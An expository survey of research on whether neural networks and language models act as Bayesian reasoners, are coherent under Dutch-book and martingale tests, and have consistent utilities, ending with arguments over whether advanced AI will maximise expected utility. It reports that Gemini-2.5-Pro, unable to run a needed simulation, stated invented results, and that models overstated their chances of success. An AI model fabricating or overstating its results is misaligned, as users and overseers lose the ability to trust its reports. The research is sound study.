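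Both networks behaved almost exactly like the corresponding Bayesians. Over 256 tosses of the first kind of coin, knowing the right prior saved an ideal Bayesian 2.290 bits, and having the right training saved a network 2.293 bits.

Networks had to be larger to learn harder patterns. In one test, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently, and the code matching symbols to pairs differed in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian who knew how Feder and Urbanke generated the sequences lost 0.038 bits per symbol more than someone who knew the code and the probabilities. Against the same baseline, a Bayesian who ignored the pairs lost 0.124 bits more. Networks with two layers lost 0.134 and 0.143 more, so they had missed the pattern. Networks with eight layers and more training lost 0.040 more.

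The networks also made the same mistakes as an ideal Bayesian. Feder and Urbanke trained some networks with a fixed code for 64 symbols and then shuffled the symbols without warning, so that the two hidden values were no longer independent. A Bayesian with the training prior could never learn the new pattern. In theory, this would permanently add 2.237 bits per symbol to its loss in one such test. After 1,024 symbols, the loss was 2.299 bits per symbol for the ideal Bayesian and 2.309 for the network. Few other methods would fail by the same amount, so this is better evidence of Bayesian inference than good predictions, which many methods might make.

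Aswadi and colleagues tried to recover a network's posterior as well as its predictions. They gave 32 results, 5 of them heads, to a network trained on coin flips, then continued the sequence many times by sampling from the network's own predictions. The spread of the frequencies of heads across these long continuations closely matched the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives for the coin's chance of heads.

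Networks don't always end up with the prior that fits their training best, however. Suppose a network is trained on many sequences drawn from a fixed set of a few thousand tasks. A Bayesian who knew this would consider only those tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that, once the set contains enough tasks, a transformer behaves as though any task of the same general kind were possible. This makes it somewhat worse on the training tasks and better on new ones. Aswadi and colleagues report that other researchers found a network may generalise in this way early in training but return to the familiar tasks later. The network's inductive bias evidently matters as well as the data.

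The designers of TabPFN, a network for small tables of data, intended it to approximate Bayesian inference and used this theory to decide how to train it. Like other models in its family, TabPFN learns from artificial datasets. Its designers chose a prior over the ways tables might arise, generated a huge number of tables from it and trained a transformer to predict the missing entries. The finished network reads a real table as its prompt and makes its predictions in a single pass. Aswadi and colleagues describe it as the best available method for small tables.

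The training text supplies a language model's prior, and developers influence that prior by choosing the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on each combination of a public dataset and a public training recipe from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They used small models and fairly easy benchmarks, so the ratio may differ for large models. But the result fits Howson's view that a good inductive inference depends on an assumption about the world that coherence doesn't supply. Developers put much of that assumption into a language model when they choose which web pages to keep.

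### The martingale property

No one knows the true prior for ordinary text, so researchers can't compare a large language model with an ideal Bayesian as Feder and Urbanke did. They can still test whether the model's predictions fit together over time. A reasoner's predictions have the martingale property if the present prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after learning more. After ten heads, Ben's credence in another is 11/12. If it comes, his credence will be 12/13, and if it doesn't, 11/13. The average is

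11/12 × 12/13 + 1/12 × 11/13 = 11/12,

which is where he started. If he expected to be more confident later, on average, he should be more confident already.

Researchers apply the test by letting a model extend a sequence from its own predictions many times and checking whether its average prediction drifts. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes did this in 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral, using artificial tasks such as tosses of a biased coin. The average predictions drifted, and the three researchers concluded that in-context learning in such models is not Bayesian in general.

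That conclusion is right about a particular kind of Bayesian. Clara, who is coherent and conditionalizes, would also fail. After ten heads, her credence in heads on the next toss is 1/12, or 0.083, but the average of the credences she expects to have one toss later is

1/12 × 1/13 + 11/12 × 2/13 ≈ 0.147.

Clara's two numbers are consistent because the first is for the eleventh toss and the second is for the twelfth. She doesn't treat the tosses as repeated draws from one unknown source. If she did, she would give every future toss the same probability of heads. Like Clara, any model that predicts one token at a time defines coherent probabilities for whole sequences, which can be found by multiplying its predictions for each token. The failures that Falck and colleagues found therefore count against the claim that language models treat the examples in a prompt as evidence about a single hidden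 source, but they don't show that no prior fits the models' behaviour.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the same question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt, and recorded the exact probability it gave each option at each step. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they first asked the model the question several times separately and put those answers at the start of the prompt.

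They then fine-tuned Llama and a second model, OLMo-3-7B, to make each model's immediate predictions match the average of its predictions a few answers later. This greatly reduced the drift in both models on 50 questions from three benchmarks.

Stability was a weak sign of good inference. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78 percent of the time when asked normally. When it answered repeatedly without any starting answers, the answer it settled on was right only 50 percent of the time. With five starting answers it was back at 78 percent, and the fine-tuned version scored 77 or 78. Fine-tuning mostly improved how well the model's probabilities matched the results, but not on every benchmark. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of Bayesian inference. A program that repeated one of its earlier answers at random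 would have the property exactly, even with no information about the question.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, applied similar tests to transformers they had trained to choose among simulated slot machines with unknown payouts. Under ideal conditions, this training would produce a network that carries out Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and plays the machine that would be best if that hypothesis were true. For a Bayesian, only each machine's number of plays and total winnings matter. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the order of past plays, or altered individual payouts while keeping each machine's average the same. The networks' choices changed systematically in every such test. Two of the three types of network could also predict payouts, and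 these failed the martingale test in almost every setting. Yet in some games the networks won about as much as Thompson sampling did.

Chen and colleagues then redesigned the network so that it could not respond to the order of past plays. It still failed the other tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause.

These failures are compatible with Feder and Urbanke's results because the two groups asked different questions. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 samples in each test, enough to detect very small differences, so their tiny p-values show that the differences are real but not how much they matter. Feder and Urbanke measured the size of the difference and found that it was usually below 0.01 bits per token for their largest networks. A network can be that close to a Bayesian and still fail such a sensitive test. The claim that networks approximate Bayesian inference is therefore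 well supported for small networks that learn from sources with a known prior, but much less so for large language models.

### Writing the calculation down

A language model can also use Bayes' theorem as a person does, by working through it in writing. Developers train many recent models to reason at length before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared such models with and without this reasoning.

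In one test, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of fictional proteins. Each world had eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, and the prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret the results. The model chose experiments one at a time and stated its credence in each kind of protein after each result. In the other test, the model played Twenty Questions to identify an animal, and the researchers checked whether its credences followed from its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal.

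Without reasoning, all five models ended both tests with at least 30 percentage points less credence in the right answer than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. In the protein test, the newer models often picked the right protein, but their confidence was too high or too low. The older models did no better than guessing.

With reasoning, three newer models calculated almost exactly the right credences in the protein test, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, did as well as the exact Bayesian. It was also mostly consistent in Twenty Questions for up to ten questions. A harder version of the protein test had no exact solution. Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly identified this and the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian.

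This evidence differs in kind from Feder and Urbanke's. A forager who can use Bayes' theorem on paper may still have poor hunches about mushrooms, and the protein prompt supplied the prior and the other probabilities, which are usually the hardest to find. The result does show that the theorem is a useful tool for a machine, whatever happens inside its network. Filbry and colleagues would still have the model keep an explicit record of its credences, but they suggest that developers may no longer need the outside program that does the updating in some Bayesian control systems.

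Training can also improve a model's intuitive judgments. Linlu Qiu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and the language models became better at updating. Correct answers show only what happened, while a Bayesian model's predictions also show how far weak evidence should shift a belief. The language models learned from these predictions by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference. Their improvement implies that ordinary training had left them some way from the Bayesian ideal.

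### Log loss as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also described the predictor as a compressor. The two are equivalent because a good code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a model with a lower log loss can compress text into less space. Perplexity is log loss expressed on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing the result of a fair coin toss.

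Pachocki proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare models and agree on safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

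Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an undramatic explanation: OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with its training, then applied two years of saved-up research and computing power all at once.

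A model's capability depends on more than how well it predicts text, which is what the loss measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code. In Anthropic's figures, which Lorica (2026) discusses in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, the capability of openly available reasoning models has risen about half as fast as it has among the best of them.

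Kaplan used these figures to criticise log loss as a basis for safety limits, but they also limit what a Bayesian can claim. The argument that networks approximate a posterior applies to training that lowers log loss. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for completing tasks, and afterwards the probability it assigns to a token is partly a tendency to act, not just a forecast of text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and reasoning.

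### Inventing hypotheses

Conditionalization can't supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, such as the third species of mushroom that the forager left out. Trained networks can now do something like this in mathematics. One of OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased model with the same initial training. To solve a problem that mathematicians had long failed to solve, a model has to come up with intermediate claims that are in no textbook and find the few that work among a vast number that don't.

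This looks like the process of guesswork and criticism that Deutsch describes, except that a network's guesses come from weights shaped by data and practice. A Bayesian can fairly describe the model as searching with a kind of prior over every proof that anyone could write, including the new one, because a language model gives some probability to every string of tokens. But no one could have written this prior down before training, and the axioms of probability also permit countless priors that would never have led to a proof.

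Mathematics is also an unusually favourable test of invention, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author thought of it. A model can therefore make thousands of bad guesses and lose only time. But if a coin has landed heads ten times, no proof checker can reject the theory that it always lands "hails", and testing that theory requires another toss.

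## Whether language models are coherent and whether coherence makes them more accurate

People ask language models how likely it is that a treatment will work or a share price will fall. They usually ask one question at a time, so they don't notice when a model's answers contradict each other. Researchers look for these contradictions by searching for sets of bets that a model's answers imply are fair but that would lose money whatever happens. Some have also checked whether the models that lose least on such bets forecast best.

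### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

We can check whether a set of forecasts is coherent without waiting for the outcomes, as we must to check accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using representation theorems to score language models for coherence, and perhaps to train them. The theorems give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for coherence, so if a model's answers meet them, no further test of those answers could show the model to be incoherent.

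For probabilities, the test relies on de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books. Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to a list of events, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices, each paying 1 euro if its event happens. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for tickets sold. For each possible outcome, let eᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The largest sure profit is then

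L = max over bets of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (eᵢ − pᵢ)], where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses the bets with the best worst-case result. The total number of tickets is limited because otherwise the bettor could double any sure profit by doubling every bet. Choosing the bets is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. L is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

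The commuter has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The bettor sells the commuter half a ticket on each, collects 0.60 euros and pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains, so L is 0.10. L also measures how far the credences are from coherence. It is the smallest number such that changing each credence by at most that much can make them all coherent. The commuter could do this by lowering both credences by 0.10.

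Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't obvious that a model's answers should be consistent across different roles.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to forecasts of share prices. For each of 100 stock-days (one share on one date in late 2025), they showed the models the share's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, as if 14 different users had asked.

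In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, which leaves a sure profit of

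(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.0111.

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average sure profit of about 0.002 per unit staked. Even this model allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could explain only 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average of 0.199. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by coherence and accuracy were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order).

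The models' Brier scores are close together partly because nobody can predict the next day's returns very well. A forecaster who gave each range a probability of 1/4 would be coherent and would score 0.214 whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar could confidently separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models by coherence, but only 32 by accuracy. Several models' training data may also have included the period they were forecasting. The correlation is therefore good evidence that coherence and accuracy go together on this task, but we can learn little from it about how much accuracy a more coherent model gains.

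In the experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, the incoherence was not mainly random, since 95 percent of the answers were identical across five runs. Questions that linked two shares or two days increased it. So did irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and some remarks raised the sure profit about tenfold. Incoherence also increased when the model was told to count how many past returns fell in each range, but decreased when it was given the counts. When the model had to give all 14 probabilities in one answer, the sure profit almost disappeared, so the model could evidently make its answers fit together when it was given all the questions at once.

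### Forecasts of real events

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already compared consistency with accuracy on questions about politics, sport, business and other news. They tested eight language models from 2024, with and without instructions to reason first, on ten logical rules. For each rule, they calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning and compared this with the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

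| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule for conditional probabilities was a much better guide to accuracy than the rule for negation. One likely reason is that a forecaster can satisfy the rule for negation without effort by answering 0.5 to everything. Those answers break the rule for conditional probabilities, which requires the probability that both events happen to be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

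Paleka and colleagues warn that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. Consistency scores are still useful because they are available immediately. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on events that will be settled by 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar measured sure profits of about 0.007 to 0.008 on returns two, five and ten years ahead.

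### Which causes which

A model that is accurate on a whole set of related questions is also close to coherent. If each of its probabilities is within 0.01 of the correct one, they can be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.01, and no bettor can be sure of winning more than 0.01 per unit staked. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow is coherent and will almost certainly be wrong.

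Becoming coherent guarantees a small gain in accuracy. Predd and colleagues' theorem shows that, whatever happens, replacing a model's probabilities with the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error by at least the square of the distance between the two sets. At least 0.199² / 14, or about 0.003, of Mistral Small 3.2's Brier score was therefore due to incoherence. This is roughly a seventh of the gap between the most and least accurate models. For a model with a sure profit of 0.01, the guaranteed gain is less than 0.00001.

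The gain in accuracy also applies to the answers taken together, and may not improve the answer to the question someone asked. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8. A model correctly gives 0.8 when asked about rain, then misreads the question whether it will stay dry and gives 0.8 again. As with Joshua's coin, the nearest coherent answers are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them lowers the expected total squared error from 0.68 to 0.50, but raises the expected error on the rain question from 0.16 to 0.25. The misreading causes both the incoherence and the inaccuracy, and making the answers coherent doesn't correct it.

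Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, adjusted the answers to be consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably make it more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. Andrews reports that Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a model in 2025 by rewarding it for accurate forecasts. Its violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency rules fell, although the training didn't target them.

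Making a model more accurate doesn't always make it more coherent. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 55 to 86 percent, but the sure profit a bettor could typically make from its probabilities for a claim and its negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331. The model had learned to answer the questions it practised, but its answers to the negated versions had not improved to match. Accuracy guarantees coherence only when the model is accurate on all the related questions.

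Dragonevskiy then trained models against a bettor, penalizing any sure profit the bettor could make on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats. The typical profit on negations fell to 0.003. But two of the four runs collapsed into consistent but useless answers. Sometimes the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5, and sometimes it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts. Average accuracy was 79 percent, lower than without the bettor.

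A second experiment also penalised the squared error on claims whose truth was known, including negated ones. Eight of ten runs were then stable:

| Training | Sure profit on negations | Sure profit between formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts, squared error and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

The models became far more coherent, but the difference in accuracy was within the noise. In a test without the bettor, the squared-error penalty alone cut the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the disagreement between formats. The models were small and a single researcher did the work, so the figures may not carry over to the leading models. But they fit the rest of the evidence, which suggests that coherence by itself adds little accuracy. The strong correlations between coherence and accuracy across models probably arise mostly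 because accuracy produces coherence and because some skills, such as reading questions correctly and seeing how events are related, improve both.

### What incoherent updating costs

A model that lacks the martingale property is incoherent over time, because its present prediction differs from the average of its expected future ones. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects decisions in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, using statistical models and fairly small networks rather than language models. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the present probability and the average future one. They show that a bettor can be sure of taking up to D / (1 + D) of the model's wealth. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.75 now but the average of its expected predictions tomorrow is 0.50, D is 0.25 and the bettor can take up to a fifth.

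Their main examples are decisions about which data to collect next. Suppose a model has to choose between two medical tests, and its uncertainty about the diagnosis, in bits, is as follows:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the present prediction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty of the average future prediction | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average uncertainty after the test | 0.6 | 0.5 |

One standard method subtracts the last row from the first, and test B scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. Another subtracts the last row from the second, and test A scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. For a coherent model the first two rows are always equal, so the methods agree and people use them interchangeably. Here, part of test B's apparent benefit comes from the model's prediction that it will become more confident whatever the result.

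Reason and colleagues compared the two methods for eight approximately Bayesian models on 1,000 simulated problems. The methods chose different data in 26 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model, and the first method did worse on average. More incoherent models had more distorted scores for their options. However, how much a disagreement hurt performance was unrelated to incoherence and depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two models were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement hurt performance nearly nine times as much for the less accurate one.

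Incoherence can still do serious damage. In another experiment, a simple regression model that used the first method collected worse data than it would have by choosing at random. With the second method, the same model did almost as well as an exact Bayesian. It made the same predictions from any given data in both cases, so this experiment shows the harm from incoherence more clearly than any comparison between different models.

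The most accurate models were not the most coherent. One version or another of TabPFN, the network for small tables of data, had the best log loss on seven of eight real datasets. On all five classification datasets, it was at least ten times as incoherent as a cruder method that was usually less accurate. As Reason and colleagues point out, a model that updates exactly by Bayes' theorem is perfectly coherent even if its assumptions are false. One example is the statistician who considered only 0.4 and 0.7 as a fair coin's chance of heads.

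### Understanding as freedom from Dutch books

Dragonevskiy wants to use Dutch books to settle whether language models understand what they say. On one philosophical view, a word's meaning consists in the inferences it permits. Someone who understands "higher than" knows that if one mountain is higher than another, the second is not higher than the first. Dragonevskiy proposes that a model understands a set of words to a certain degree if no bettor can guarantee a profit above some small amount ε by combining bets on at most *k* related claims. The limit on *k* is needed because checking full coherence becomes computationally impractical as the number of claims grows, so no real agent could be expected to pass a complete test.

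The definition also requires a model to give the same answer however someone phrases the question, and ordinary training on text works against this. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it. The first group wrote 60 percent of the formal text, and the second wrote 60 percent of the informal text. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A bettor could buy a ticket at the lower price and sell one at the higher price, for a sure profit of 0.20. The predictor is right about the text, because style is evidence of who is writing, but a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not fix the problem.

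Dragonevskiy planned to abandon the project if the typical sure profit was below 0.05 for every model. In the first test, it was between 0.000 and 0.024 for the four small models tested. A later analysis of the same data found larger profits between formats and on particular subjects. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the typical profit was 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains was higher. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than".

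That is a useful discovery about the model, but a poor reason to adopt the definition. A program that answers 0.5 to every question would pass at the lowest level, and so count as understanding every word in the language. Dragonevskiy recognises this problem and adds truth and calibration to the training, but not to the definition. Larger versions of Qwen had the opposite fault and scored well partly because they were almost certain of nearly everything. The definition also gives odd results for people. Most of the students who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller knew what "and" and "bank teller" meant.

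Dragonevskiy accepts that a coherent believer in a flat earth would pass, and that the definition covers only one part of understanding, the drawing of inferences. Even for that part, a guaranteed profit from betting against a model is better evidence that its answers are unstable than that it lacks concepts.

### Testing preferences

Andrews proposes similar tests for preferences, including one based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about shopping. Suppose a shopper has 10 euros to spend each day. On Monday apples cost 1 euro and loaves 2, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. Each day the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for 8 euros, so Monday's choice implies a preference for Monday's basket, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite. No utility function fits both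 choices. The standard score for this shopper is 8/10, or 0.8, and a consistent shopper scores 1. Andrews reports that Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 problems of this kind in 2023, and that it scored above 0.997 on average, higher than people do. Those problems involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes mistakes less likely.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples formed a cycle. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes as models got larger. Some of the utilities were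 disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

These results don't establish completeness, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". Someone with a preferential gap between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist would also have to pick one, and the experiment would record a preference. To detect a gap, a researcher has to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice.

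Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did something similar. They took 100 of the same statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had 16 versions of recent models compare each one with 30 other statements. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved A over B. A series of seven passed only if improving the statement never made the model less likely to choose it. On average, 59.5 percent of series passed, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. When the models saw two versions of a statement together, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time, so they could tell which version was better.

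Larger models were not reliably more coherent. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than the full-sized one. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models, raising the smallest one's score from 25 to 58 percent. One other model, GLM-4.5, did worse with reasoning.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. A single dip anywhere in a series of seven counts as a failure, so if each of the six steps had a 92 percent chance of going the right way, only about 61 percent of series would pass. The test is lenient in another respect, because a model that ignored the improvements completely would always pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its choices changed unusually little as the statements improved. A model that chooses A over B, but B over an improved A, may also have a preferential gap instead of a cycle, and a forced choice can't distinguish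 the two. Ajayi and colleagues still show that a utility function fitted to one set of choices can predict closely related choices poorly.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned first. For continuity and independence, however, the sample prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. One asked it to choose between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. A model that follows the instruction and does the arithmetic correctly will satisfy these two axioms, whatever it would have chosen without the instruction.

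Tak and colleagues also found that most of their models nearly always preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mixture. This resembles the ambiguity aversion that Ellsberg described, which violates expected utility theory, but the preference alone is consistent with the theory when only a red ball wins, as in the sample prompt. A model with a credence of 0.5 in red from either urn would be indifferent and could break every tie the same way, and one with a slightly lower credence in red from the unknown urn would have a reason to avoid it. To show a violation, the models would also have to prefer the known urn when black wins.

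Andrews's last proposal is to test credences and utilities together, through a model's choices among investments. Apparently nobody has yet tried this on a language model, but Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) came close with a different method in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered each model a series of programming jobs, chosen so that it could do half of them. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model stated its estimated chance of success and then accepted or declined the job.

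The models' decisions fitted expected utility theory, given the chances of success they had stated, but those chances were too high. A model that puts its chance of success at 0.8 expects to gain $0.60 from a job and should accept it, but if it accepts every job, it will gain nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to turn down about half the jobs, and its profits rose, but its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this difference to strong risk aversion. The model's caution thus made up for part of the error in its stated chances, and someone who saw only its decisions could have wrongly concluded that it estimated those chances accurately.

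## Whether advanced AI will or should maximise expected utility

Recent language models still fail many tests of coherence, but some researchers expect more capable systems to pass them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI would come to behave as if it maximised expected utility, and Yudkowsky later developed the argument. The argument is that highly capable systems will avoid being exploited, and that they can do so only by acting as if they maximised expected utility. Critics reject both claims. Some add that developers can choose which axioms their systems satisfy, and might do better to leave one out.

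### The argument for the prediction

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which presents Yudkowsky's version, includes an example from Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Unlike the academic in the dean's office, who lost money to a trader, this person loses out even though nobody is exploiting them.

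In a longer example, Robert is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more than he could have. To avoid every mistake of this kind, he has to act as if he put the same price on each life, though he doesn't have to think of a figure.

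Robert's goal already ranks every outcome, so his example can't show why an agent should have complete preferences. Arbital adds Alice, who has eight apples and an orange and no settled view of how the two fruits compare. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with an orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with. She could have prevented this by trading at a consistent rate, but also by remembering what she had given up and following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. So although the example is a good argument against waste, it isn't a good argument for complete preferences.

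Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He replies that a very capable machine may still look coherent to people, because any mistakes it makes will be too subtle for them to notice.

### Bales's criticism

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds three premises in the argument and rejects them all. The first is that a money pump supports each axiom. Nobody has found one for continuity, and a system might have a reason to violate it. For example, a system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then pay a fixed price to remove even the smallest chance of such suffering. A swindler could promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere. Bales suspects that the money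 pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour, but doesn't defend this view.

The second premise is that advanced AI will avoid money pumps. Developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all help to make AI more capable, and falling for money pumps looks like a weakness. Bales answers that avoiding them is less useful than it seems, because to run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences and control the things it wants. Fraud, threats and better information are more common ways of taking advantage of people, and they work on coherent agents too.

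Protection also has drawbacks. The same effort could instead improve the system's knowledge of finance, for example, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable in a detailed model of the world. Another drawback arises if a system with cyclic preferences designs its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle might prefer A to C, and would then pay to exchange C for A, which is a worse outcome by the first system's preferences.

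Company boards survive fierce competition although majority voting can give them cyclic preferences. For example, three directors may rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, best first. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Omohundro's taxi rides partly answer Bales, because they waste the traveller's time even if nobody is trying to exploit the traveller. But the boards' survival suggests that an organisation can tolerate a cycle that rarely causes trouble.

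The third premise is that knowing a system maximised expected utility would let us make useful predictions about it. Since any behaviour maximises some utility function, we would also need to know roughly which one the system maximised. Bales suggests studying the goals that current training methods produce, or assuming that advanced systems will have fairly simple utility functions.

Bales accepts a weaker claim, that development will probably push AI systems towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they meet often and in which people could exploit them. On this view, expected utility theory is one useful model of advanced AI among several.

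### Where the pressure would come from

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion, that there is some pressure towards coherence but it may often be too weak to matter. For a system to correct its own incoherence, roughly four things have to be true:

- It can detect the incoherence.
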